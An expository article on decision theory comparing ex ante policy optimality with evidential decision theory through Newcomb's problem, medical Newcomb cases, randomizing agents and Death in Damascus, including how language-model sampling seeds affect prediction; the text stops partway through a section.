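# When choosing the policy with the highest expected return agrees with evidential decision theory, and when it does not

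## The two ways of scoring a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given its beliefs and goals. One can evaluate either a single act or the agent's policy, the general rule by which it acts. It usually does not matter which, because a good policy is one that produces good acts. It can matter when part of the environment predicts how the agent decides and responds to the prediction. This happens to a mild degree when an employer hires based on a guess about an applicant's honesty, and more strongly when a program deals with others who can read its source code.

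A choice can be scored in two ways. One uses the average return of the whole policy, computed before anything happens. The other, used by evidential decision theory (EDT), is the expected return given that the agent takes a certain act in the situation it now faces. Whether the same choice scores highest both ways depends on the details of the problem, and one well-known puzzle illustrates most of those details.

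### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, the small prize K. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000, the large prize M, or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice. It put M in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is very reliable, but does not know the forecast.

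| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

EDT and its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the products. They differ in which probability they use.

Under EDT the agent chooses the act a with the highest expected return conditional on taking a, given everything observed so far. Write R for the return, here the money won, and suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever act the agent takes. Then

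E[R | one-box] = pM

E[R | two-box] = (1 − p)M + K

One-boxing scores higher when (2p − 1)M exceeds K, or equivalently when p exceeds 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 0.5005. The predictor therefore needs to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, Nozick reported that many readers had worked out the same threshold. At 95% reliability, the figure used in Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, one-boxing scores 950,000 and two-boxing scores 51,000.

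Under CDT the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Here that includes the contents of the opaque box, because the predictor has already acted. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing scores qM and two-boxing scores qM + K, which is K more whatever q is. The table shows the same result, since the lower row is $1,000 better in each column.

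Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to a single term. Call the contents of the box the hidden state s. EDT weights each state by P(s | a), its probability given the act, and CDT weights it by P(s). In their version of the puzzle the box is full or empty with equal probability, and the agent's act fits the contents except with a small probability ε. Bayes' rule gives

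P(full | one-box) = ½(1 − ε) / [½(1 − ε) + ½ε] = 1 − ε

so the act is strong evidence about the box although it has no effect on it. The calculation works only if the agent gives every act some positive probability, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. This will matter wherever a predictor is perfect.

The causal version is usually written E[R | do(a)]. The "do" means that one imagines setting the act from outside, so that it no longer depends on the agent's character or code. An act set this way is therefore no evidence about the forecast.

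The argument for one-boxing is that people who do it nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand. To argue for two-boxing, Schwarz imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes. Among the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, Nozick counted 89 for one box and 37 for two. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle after more than fifty years.

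### Policies and what responds to them

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each thing the agent might observe, the act it takes or the probabilities of its acts. The return R is the total reward from one run through the problem. The *ex ante* expected return of a policy is its average return, computed before any observation:

J(π) = E[R | π]

The policy with the highest J(π) is the *ex ante* optimal policy. Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies, "always one-box" and "always two-box". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, compute the expected return of each when the predictor is 75% accurate. One-boxing has an expected return of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. These are also the EDT scores at p = 0.75. The two standards agree here because the agent sees no evidence about the prediction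 and adopting either policy amounts to taking the act it prescribes, but not every problem meets these conditions.

J(π) is a familiar quantity in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. The environment here is unusual, however. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, so a policy affects the environment only through the acts it produces. Everitt and colleagues call this picture dualistic and find it accurate for a program that plays chess or video games. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that this picture fails where predictors, people, other AI agents or institutions anticipate what the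 agent will do.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models these cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and transitions may depend on the policy as well as on the state and the act. Its example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, when other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful days will probably look better, with fewer accidents but somewhat longer journeys. Now suppose a manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, and everyone learns that they never take risks. Other drivers cut them off and refuse them right of way, so journeys become much longer and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment compared careful and aggressive acts under one mixed policy, so its results do not show the return of a policy of always driving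 carefully.

Bell and colleagues put Newcomb's problem in the same form, with smaller prizes. Let x be the probability with which the policy one-boxes, and let the predictor fill the opaque box with probability x. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5. One-boxing then pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10x, so for any fixed policy two-boxing is better by 5. But the return of the policy as a whole is

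J = x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

which rises steadily with x and is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Comparing the acts with the policy held fixed gives one answer at every x, and comparing the policies gives the other.

### Before and after the observation

With an observation o in the problem, the two scores are

*ex ante*: J(π) = E[R | π]

EDT: E[R | o, a]

J(π) scores a whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it may never meet, while E[R | o, a] scores a single act. J(π) is also evaluated from the standpoint before the observation, whereas E[R | o, a] takes o as given and is used only to find the best act from there.

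One of these can change without the other. Everitt and colleagues show this by extending EDT to agents that act many times. In action-evidential decision theory, the agent treats its next act as evidence about the hidden state. In policy-evidential decision theory, it treats its whole future policy as evidence, although it still conditions on everything it has seen. They describe the contrast as between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. Under the policy-evidential rule, the agent notes at the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health and skips the doctor. Under the action-evidential rule, it does not count this as evidence until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor.

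Here, "EDT" on its own means the action-evidential form. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this form as the basis for a theory of learning agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. When there is only one decision to make, the action-evidential and policy-evidential scores are the same, so any remaining gap between EDT and J(π) must come from the timing of the observation or from randomness in the policy.

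For a problem with a single decision, the connection between the two scores can be written out:

J(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) Σ_a π(a | o) E[R | o, a, π]

The inner sum is the average return once the agent has seen o. The outer sum weights each observation by how often the agent sees it, and that weight, P(o | π), may depend on the policy. The weight is irrelevant to an agent that has already seen o, but before the observation it can affect which policy scores highest more than the rest of the formula does.

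*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first box contains $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money there. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent sees the million. Taking both boxes now yields $1,001,000 and taking only the second yields $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. Comparing policies *ex ante* favours leaving the $1,000 behind when the second box is full. An agent that does this, and takes both boxes when the second is empty, averages $990,010, while an agent that always takes both averages $11,000.

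Like J(π), updateless decision theories leave the observation out of the score. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes one such theory, in which the agent scores its decision rule by a kind of intervention instead of by conditioning.

### How early is "ex ante"?

*Ex ante* means "beforehand", but it does not specify how long beforehand or with what beliefs. For a causal decision theorist, these details can change which choice is best. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The fine exceeds K, so even a CDT agent will one-box once bound by the contract. A CDT agent signs if it receives the offer before the forecast, because signing will cause the predictor to fill the box, but declines if the offer comes afterward. An EDT agent does not need the contract at either time, because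 it expects to one-box anyway.

For this reason, a defender of CDT can accept part of the case for one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT may imply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, but irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose.

There may also be no moment at which choosing a policy would affect the forecast. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that works from the agent's genes. A commitment to one-box made after birth has no effect on the forecast, so the causally best policy is to two-box. One-boxing would be the best policy only if the agent could choose its own genes before birth. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a decision theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could impose it on a whole population. With a predictor accurate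 enough for EDT agents to one-box, EDT does better than CDT only if imposing CDT in place of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than K/M, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. In the genetic case, imposing CDT does not raise that probability, so CDT does better.

From here on, J(π) has the evidential reading, which avoids this difficulty. Cooper and colleagues define it by conditioning on the policy, using the probabilities given in the problem, and counting any dependence between policy and prediction, causal or not. An agent with the one-boxing policy probably has one-boxing genes, so J(π) is higher for one-boxing in the genetic case too. To compute J(π), we fix a policy, work out how the predictor behaves given that policy, and average the return over the possible outcomes. If there is a moment early enough for the whole dependence to be causal, the result equals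 the causal score from that moment.

### The order of work

A problem of this kind must first specify the predictor, because the basic story leaves too much open. In Nozick's statement in Gardner's column, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose by some random event, a rule that many retellings omit. Under this rule, an agent that tosses a fair coin averages $500. If the predictor can instead foresee how the coin will land, the same agent averages $500,500. Bell and colleagues assume a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the toss. They think this assumption is more realistic for AI, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can predict the distribution it draws from.

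Once the predictor's behaviour is specified, one can compute J(π) for each candidate policy and E[R | o, a] for each act after each observation the agent might make. Comparing the *ex ante* optimal policy with the acts that EDT selects after each observation shows where they differ. Those are the cases in which to examine a trained agent, because its behaviour in other cases fits both standards equally well.

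## When the two scores must agree

The structure of some problems makes the two scores equal, so there is no need to compute both. In a problem with a single decision, let π_a be the policy "always a", for example "always one-box". The two scores are then E[R | a] and J(π_a) = E[R | π_a].

### The proof

An agent's act is evidence about which policy it has. Averaging over the policies it might have gives

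E[R | a] = Σ_π P(π | a) E[R | π, a]

which holds in every problem. Now suppose that the act reveals the policy, meaning that only agents with the policy π_a ever take a. Then P(π_a | a) = 1, and a single term of the sum remains:

E[R | a] = E[R | π_a, a]

An agent with the policy π_a is certain to take a, so once we know the policy, observing the act adds no information. The right-hand side is therefore E[R | π_a], which is J(π_a). This argument does not apply to agents that randomize, because the same act can then come from many policies.

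E[R | π_a] is the average return among agents that have the policy. A trainer who installs the policy in a program and measures the return gets E[R | do(π_a)]. The two are equal if the environment is linked to the act only through the policy. A predictor that works from the agent's source code meets this condition, since it reacts to the code in the same way whoever wrote it. The condition fails when another factor shapes both the policy and the environment. The two values can then differ, because installing the policy breaks its connection with that factor, while conditioning on the policy leaves the connection in place.

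The proof also assumes that the agent sees nothing informative before it acts. Otherwise EDT uses E[R | o, a], which can differ from E[R | a], as it did with the two transparent boxes. When all these conditions hold,

E[R | a] = E[R | π_a] = E[R | do(π_a)]

and EDT ranks the acts exactly as J ranks the policies that always take them.

The causal diagram that MacDermott and colleagues draw for Newcomb's problem has this structure, with a separate variable for the agent's decision rule and arrows from it to the act and to the mechanism that produces the prediction. The only path between the act and the prediction runs through the rule, so the act is evidence about the prediction only because it is evidence about the rule. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that one can estimate the EDT score without an experiment, by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what each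 one saw, did and received.

### How accurate the predictor must be

The proof does not require a perfect predictor. If the forecast matches the policy with probability q, always one-boxing averages qM and always two-boxing averages (1 − q)M + K, the same as the EDT scores for a predictor of that accuracy. The threshold of 0.5005 therefore applies to J as well. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes, so it rises to 0.55 if the large prize is ten times the small one.

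Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one.

The predictor has to be accurate for each act separately. Let q₁ be the probability of a correct forecast for one-boxers and q₂ the probability for two-boxers. One-boxing scores higher when (q₁ + q₂ − 1)M exceeds K. Suppose 90% of people two-box and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. It is right 90% of the time, but q₁ is 0 and q₂ is 1. The opaque box is always empty, so two-boxing is better by K on both scores.

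The agent's knowledge of itself can also be an informative observation. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which Newcomb's problem is a game show with an oracle that is right 99% of the time. The oracle asked one contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Her classmates are scoffing at the previous contestant for taking one box. Neal observes that she can infer that nearly all philosophy students two-box, and therefore that her opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so under EDT she should take both.

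More limited self-knowledge changes the scores but not which choice scores higher. Neal calculated the effect for a predictor that is right 70% of the time and sorts people into two groups of equal size. The participant knows her group and whether she has a trait that 80% of people have and the predictor cannot see. She has no idea how often each kind of person one-boxes. She should expect the predictor to be right about her with a probability of about 73% if she has the trait and about 56% if she lacks it. Even if she lacks it, one-boxing scores about 562,000 and two-boxing about 439,000.

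### A gene that causes both smoking and illness

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smokers had a high rate of cancer because certain genes caused both cancer and a desire to smoke, not because smoking caused cancer. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. But EDT seems to advise such people to stop.

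Suppose that 20% of people carry a gene of this kind. Every carrier falls ill, nobody else does, and smoking makes no difference to it. Among carriers 90% smoke, and among other people 10% do. Illness costs 1,000 and smoking is worth 10. Of every 100 people, 26 smoke, and 18 of these are carriers. The other 74 abstain, and 2 of them are carriers. Conditioning on the act gives

E[R | smoke] = 10 − 1,000 × 18/26 ≈ −682

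E[R | abstain] = −1,000 × 2/74 ≈ −27

Now suppose that someone sets the policy from outside, as training does. The probability of carrying the gene stays at 20% under either policy, so

E[R | do(always smoke)] = 10 − 200 = −190

E[R | do(always abstain)] = −200

The ranking has reversed. If nobody intervenes, the population averages −197.40. Training everyone to abstain lowers the average to −200, because it takes away the smokers' pleasure without preventing any illness.

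The gene breaks the requirement that only the policy links the act to the environment. The effect on J depends on how one interprets J. If the gene works by giving people a policy of smoking, conditioning on the policy again gives −682 and −27. Read evidentially, J still agrees with EDT, but neither predicts what a trainer would measure.

Statisticians call this situation confounding, and Sjölander uses it to compare decision theories. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs and that a decision theory affects their returns only through the acts it leads to. He proves that, under these assumptions, imposing CDT on a whole population yields at least as high an average return as imposing EDT. The smoking case fits both assumptions, but Newcomb's problem violates the second if the predictor reacts to the agent's decision theory.

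Sjölander also notes that in his model the gene can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory. EDT agents with the same correct beliefs about the population would all make the same choice, whether or not they carry the gene. The figures of 90% and 10% must therefore come at least partly from people who decide in some other way, so an EDT agent has reason to ask whether those figures apply to its own choice.

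### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT answer that an agent aware of its own inclinations would not learn about the gene from its act. The gene presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, so someone who knows whether they feel the craving already has the evidence about the gene that smoking or abstaining would otherwise provide.

Let g be the probability that the agent carries the gene, given what it feels. If the gene affects smoking only through the craving, g is the same whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking then scores 10 − 1,000g and abstaining scores −1,000g, so smoking is better by 10 at every value of g, the same margin as when someone sets the policy from outside. The craving is an informative observation even though the agent learns of it by introspection, so EDT now uses E[R | o, a] instead of E[R | a].

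The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the argument a general form, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out in terms of probabilities. Let C be the common cause, S the state of the world that the agent cares about, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational agent's act only by way of T. Once the agent knows T, its act and C are independent, and therefore

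P(S | a, T) = P(S | T)

The tickle defence is named after an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the million is in the box. Real agents seldom have such a signal, but Eells held that a sophisticated agent always knows its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle".

Critics have questioned whether agents know their desires that well. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* discusses Arif Ahmed's defence of the argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and objects that decision theory asks an agent to choose the best act given its actual beliefs and desires, which it can do without knowing what they are. Deliberation does not obviously make up for this missing knowledge. Smoking is still bad news for an agent that is only fairly confident it will smoke, while an agent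 that is certain it will smoke has already decided, and its score for abstaining is undefined.

In the post's matching case, the gene produces a desire to smoke so strong that carriers prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, and all of them smoke. The agent slightly likes smoking but greatly fears cancer. It doesn't know that it lacks the gene. Abstaining would show that it is not a carrier, so under EDT it should abstain.

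The gene might also bypass desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replied that the agent's real choice is then between trying to smoke and not smoking. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying, and the blog post accepts this answer.

A gene that affects which decision theory people follow is harder to deal with. Eells ruled it out because rational people all use the same rule. Ahmed argued that a realistic gene must also raise smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and that a decision rule could not explain this. Neal replies that careful people still follow different rules after decades of argument over Newcomb's problem, and that one can imagine a society where everyone knows about the correlation and wants to smoke. If carriers there tend towards CDT and others towards EDT,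 no craving distinguishes them, so the decision to smoke is the first sign of the gene. EDT then advises abstaining. Neal believes that one should still smoke, because abstaining would not prevent any harm.

Philosophers also dispute how an agent would acquire the knowledge that Eells takes for granted. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those it started with. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits Brian Skyrms with showing that such deliberation does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. In Skyrms's model, the agent raises its probability of choosing whichever act currently looks better and updates its beliefs about the world accordingly. This process can stop when both acts look equally good, leaving the agent undecided.

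Huttegger changes one of the assumptions and obtains agreement in more cases, including Newcomb's problem. Conflict remains only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choice. Khan applied the revised model to a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in, and fleeing costs slightly more than staying. The outcome in that problem depends on exactly how knowledge of the tickle develops during deliberation, which the model does not determine.

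Eells's reasoning also applies to Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent that already knows the inclinations the predictor relied on will take both boxes. This choice agrees with CDT and conflicts with J. An EDT agent will therefore one-box only if it has not fully observed, before it acts, whatever the predictor observed.

### Predictions made from DNA

The forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at the agent's DNA and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds a gene common among two-boxers. This is the smoking problem with different outcomes, since in both problems a gene influences the agent's choice and separately determines something the agent cares about.

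In the genetic case from Cooper and colleagues, the causal *ex ante* score depended on the moment chosen. Suppose, for example, that half of all people have a one-boxing gene and half have a two-boxing gene, and that 90% of people choose as their gene inclines them.

| What one fixes | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; condition on the act or policy | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| The policy, after birth | $500,000 | $501,000 |
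| The gene, before birth | $1,000,100 | $900 |

After birth, the box is full with probability one half under either policy, so two-boxing is better by K. Before birth, fixing the gene also fixes the contents of the box. The figures in that row are not exactly $1,000,000 and $1,000 because 10% of people act against their gene. On the evidential reading, J gives the top row, but a trainer who changes the agent's behaviour but not its DNA will measure the figures in the middle row.

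People disagree about which row should guide the agent. The forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues for one-boxing in all medical problems of this type. It gives a new example with the same structure as the smoking case, chosen because one-boxing may seem more natural in it.

It can also matter how many agents have their policy set. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor fills every opaque box if most people one-box and leaves every box empty otherwise. Suppose a participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, thinks the two equally likely and considers herself typical. If she one-boxes, the probability that the share is 70% becomes

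0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

EDT therefore scores one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $301,000. Neal holds that she should take both boxes, since her choice does not affect the forecast. If someone set only her policy from outside, the average return would be $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, which supports him. But if someone set the whole population's policy before the predictor counted, the averages would be $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A manufacturer that programs an entire fleet of self-driving cars is similarly setting the policy of a whole population when other drivers respond to how the fleet behaves.

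## When the agent chooses at random

The proof that the two scores agree does not cover agents that randomize. For them the scores can disagree even when they see nothing before they act.

Let p now stand for the probability with which the agent one-boxes. A policy-sampling predictor, like the one that Bell and colleagues used for Newcomb's problem, knows p and draws its own independent sample from it, so it fills the opaque box with probability p. With the usual prizes, the policy has an expected return of

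J(p) = p · pM + (1 − p)(pM + K) = pM + (1 − p)K

As with their smaller prizes, the best policy is always to one-box.

Suppose an EDT agent knows that its own p is 0.7. Its act comes from a random draw that the predictor never saw, so the agent learns nothing new about p from its act. The box is therefore full with probability 0.7 whichever act the agent takes, and one-boxing has an expected return of $700,000, compared with $701,000 for two-boxing. The gap is K at every p between 0 and 1. An agent that acts on this comparison will lower p and, because the gap stays the same, keep lowering it until it always two-boxes and averages $1,000.

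Raising p slightly has two effects on J. The agent one-boxes more often, losing K each time it would otherwise have two-boxed, and the predictor fills the box more often, adding M each time. When the agent already knows p, the EDT comparison includes the loss but not the gain.

### An agent unsure of its own policy

Few agents know their own probabilities exactly. Let the agent's belief about p have mean m and variance Var(p). Its act is now some evidence about p, since agents with a high p one-box more often. Bayes' rule gives

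P(full | one-box) = E[p²] / m = m + Var(p)/m

P(full | two-box) = E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − m) = m − Var(p)/(1 − m)

Here E[p²] is the probability that the agent one-boxes and the predictor's sample also comes out as one-boxing. It equals m² + Var(p). Subtracting one line from the other, multiplying by M and deducting K gives the advantage of one-boxing under EDT:

E[R | one-box] − E[R | two-box] = M · Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) − K

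EDT therefore recommends one-boxing when the ratio Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) exceeds K/M, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

If an agent regards every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, p has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the ratio is 1/3. The box is full with probability 2/3 if the agent one-boxes and 1/3 if it two-boxes. One-boxing therefore scores about $666,667 and two-boxing about $334,333, so EDT agrees with J by a wide margin.

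If an agent is almost sure of its policy and thinks p is either 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability, the ratio is 0.0004. The evidence is then worth only $400, so two-boxing is better by $600. With a mean of one half, the recommendation changes when the standard deviation of the belief about p is about 0.016.

An agent could become this sure by observing its own choices. If it starts with the uniform belief and sees n past choices, all made under the same policy, the ratio falls to 1/(n + 3), whatever those choices were. The two scores are equal after 997 choices. After 998, EDT recommends two-boxing, even if the agent has one-boxed every time.

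Being nearly certain of the act has a different effect from being nearly certain of the policy. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that p is 1 and otherwise thinks p is 0.9. It expects to one-box with probability 0.999. But two-boxing would prove that p is 0.9, which keeps the ratio at about 0.099, so one-boxing is better by about $98,000.

### What the ratio measures

Score the act as 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. Its variance, m(1 − m), splits into two parts:

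m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) is the variation between policies, and E[p(1 − p)] is the variation within a policy due to the random draw. The ratio is the share of the variation in acts that comes from differences between policies. It is also the correlation between the agent's act and the forecast, which are drawn independently from the same policy. If the agent knows p exactly, the ratio is 0. If the agent never randomizes but does not know which fixed policy it has, the ratio is 1, and the advantage from one-boxing is the full M − K.

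*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it first. He might send Uniform-bot, which plays each move a third of the time, or choose at random between Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, which each play only one move. Alice faces the same overall frequencies either way. Learning the robot's probabilities doesn't help her against Uniform-bot, but it reveals the exact move of any of the other three. If Bob sends Rock-bot 70% of the time and Uniform-bot 30%, rock comes up 80% of the time, and about 58% of the variation in whether rock comes up is due to which robot he sent.

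The forum post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* extends the case of a known policy to other decision problems. It assumes that the agent knows its own probabilities, gives every act at least a small probability, and has a source of randomness that cannot be predicted by anything in the environment. Under these conditions, EDT and CDT allow the same policies, and both recommend two-boxing. The post describes its proof as a version of the tickle defence in which knowledge of one's own policy replaces the craving.

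The post also considers the objection that the agent should compare probabilities of one-boxing instead of acts. It replies that an agent that already knows its p cannot sensibly condition on having a different one. This is convincing for an agent that has finished deliberating, but an agent that is still free to set p can treat setting it as an act. That act reveals the policy, so by the earlier proof the EDT score for choosing p is J(p), and the agent sets p to 1. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the agent is choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing or choosing the probability of one-boxing.

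### Predictors that foresee the draw

An act-matching predictor foresees the act, including the outcome of any randomness in the choice. One-boxing then has an EDT score of M and two-boxing has a score of K, even for an agent that knows its p exactly. The average return J(p) is again pM + (1 − p)K, so each policy in Newcomb's problem has the same average return under both predictors, but the EDT scores differ.

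Maximizing expected return agrees with EDT again because the value of each act no longer depends on p. J(p) is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the EDT scores, and it is highest when all the weight is on the larger one. This also holds for a predictor that matches the act with a fixed accuracy below 100%. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, build act-matching into their formal model of Newcomb's problem by discarding every case where the prediction differs from the act. They note that tossing a coin twice differs from tossing it once and copying the result. A policy-sampling predictor makes a second toss, while an act-matching predictor copies the first.

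A language model can face either predictor. The model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next in a text, and a sampling step uses pseudo-random numbers to pick one. A starting value called the seed determines those numbers. A predictor that has the model's weights, the prompt and the seed can rerun the computation and get the same answer. Without the seed, it can only do a separate run, whose answer may differ. The table gives the scores for a model that knows it one-boxes in 70% of runs.

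| What the predictor has | EDT score, one-boxing | EDT score, two-boxing | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and seed | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $700,300 |
| Weights only | $700,000 | $701,000 | $700,300 |

A program that learns the value of each act by trial and error tends to one-box when the predictor has the seed. When the predictor doesn't have it, the program can settle only on two-boxing.

A predictor without the seed can run the model many times. Bell and colleagues note that it may be infeasible to extract exact probabilities from source code, but that anyone who can run the code can estimate them by sampling. Suppose the predictor runs the model a thousand times and predicts its more common choice. If the model one-boxes 60% of the time, the box will almost certainly be full, and the model will earn about $1,000,400 on average, which is more than either fixed policy earns.

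Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar opportunity in a game of trust. Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each of them makes $20,000, and if it defects, it takes the whole $100,000. If Alice knows only the robot's probabilities, she will lend as long as it cooperates at least five times in six. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob $20,000, one that always defects gets no loan, and one that cooperates exactly five times in six earns him about $33,300 on average. In that last case Alice expects to break even on the loan, so she would lose money if she had paid to analyze the robot. She anticipates this, so she neither pays for the analysis nor lends Bob the money.

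### Death in Damascus

Randomizing can also be the best policy when the environment is hostile. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in the 1970s, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait there.

Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and make Death a policy-sampling predictor. Let x be the probability of staying. Staying is worth 10(1 − x) and fleeing is worth 10x, so

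J(x) = x · 10(1 − x) + (1 − x) · 10x = 20x(1 − x)

Always staying and always fleeing both return 0, while fleeing with probability 1/2 returns 5 and is the unique best policy. If meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, so that it returns 5, the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3.

In the original version, an EDT agent that knows its x prefers whichever act it is less likely to take. At x = 0.7, staying scores 3 and fleeing scores 7. At x = 0.5, both score 5, so the agent has no reason to change. The even mix is therefore a ratifiable policy, meaning that all its acts are still best once the environment has responded to it. It is the only ratifiable policy here, as always two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem with a policy-sampling predictor. The tie between the acts does not by itself mean that EDT recommends mixing them. If the agent can choose the mix itself, EDT recommends the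 even mix, because it scores 5 and a firm decision to go to either city scores 0. If the agent can make only firm decisions, both EDT and J are indifferent between the cities.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this Death is too weak for the story, in which nobody can escape him. Death must foresee the act, and against such a Death every mix of staying and fleeing returns 0. According to Plommer, some defenders of CDT wrongly value a mix as the average of its acts. He illustrates the mistake with two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But a gambler who must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, is sure to lose. In the same way, the draw that sends the man to a city also determines where Death is waiting.

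The man still has a way out if he can choose using a source of randomness that Death cannot predict. In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant offers him a coin of this kind for a small fee d. Under EDT, tossing it scores 5 − d and going straight to either city scores about 0, so EDT recommends the coin at any fee below 5. Ahmed presents the case as a counterexample to CDT. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu shows that the causal scores of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which beats the coin. Lu defends CDT by questioning whether a predictor this powerful could fail to foresee the toss, and argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how it could.

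A blog post with nearly the same title, *Dicing with death*, points out that the man has another possible source of randomness. If he stays undecided to the end, something other than deliberation must break the tie, and the result will look random to him. The post works out how well an agent following each theory does, depending on whether Death can foresee the coin, the tie-break, both or neither. The table below compares its results for EDT with the return of the best policy, counting staying undecided as a policy.

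| What Death can foresee | Average under EDT | Average of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 − d | 5 |
| The coin only | 0 | 5 |
| The tie-break only | 5 − d | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT falls short in the first two rows because staying undecided is not among the acts it compares. In one case the man pays for a coin he does not need, and in the other EDT permits a firm decision that Death has foreseen. If he could choose to leave the matter to the tie-break, that choice would also score 5 under EDT, and he would take it in both cases.

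## When the agent sees something before it acts

An observation can separate EDT from J(π) even if the agent never randomizes, so suppose for now that its policy is deterministic. If r(o, π) stands for E[R | o, π], the average return of an agent with policy π once it has seen o, the earlier formula for J shortens to

J(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) r(o, π)

### Changing one response

Suppose the agent changes its response to a single observation, o*, and so moves from policy π to policy π′. The change in J is the sum of three effects:

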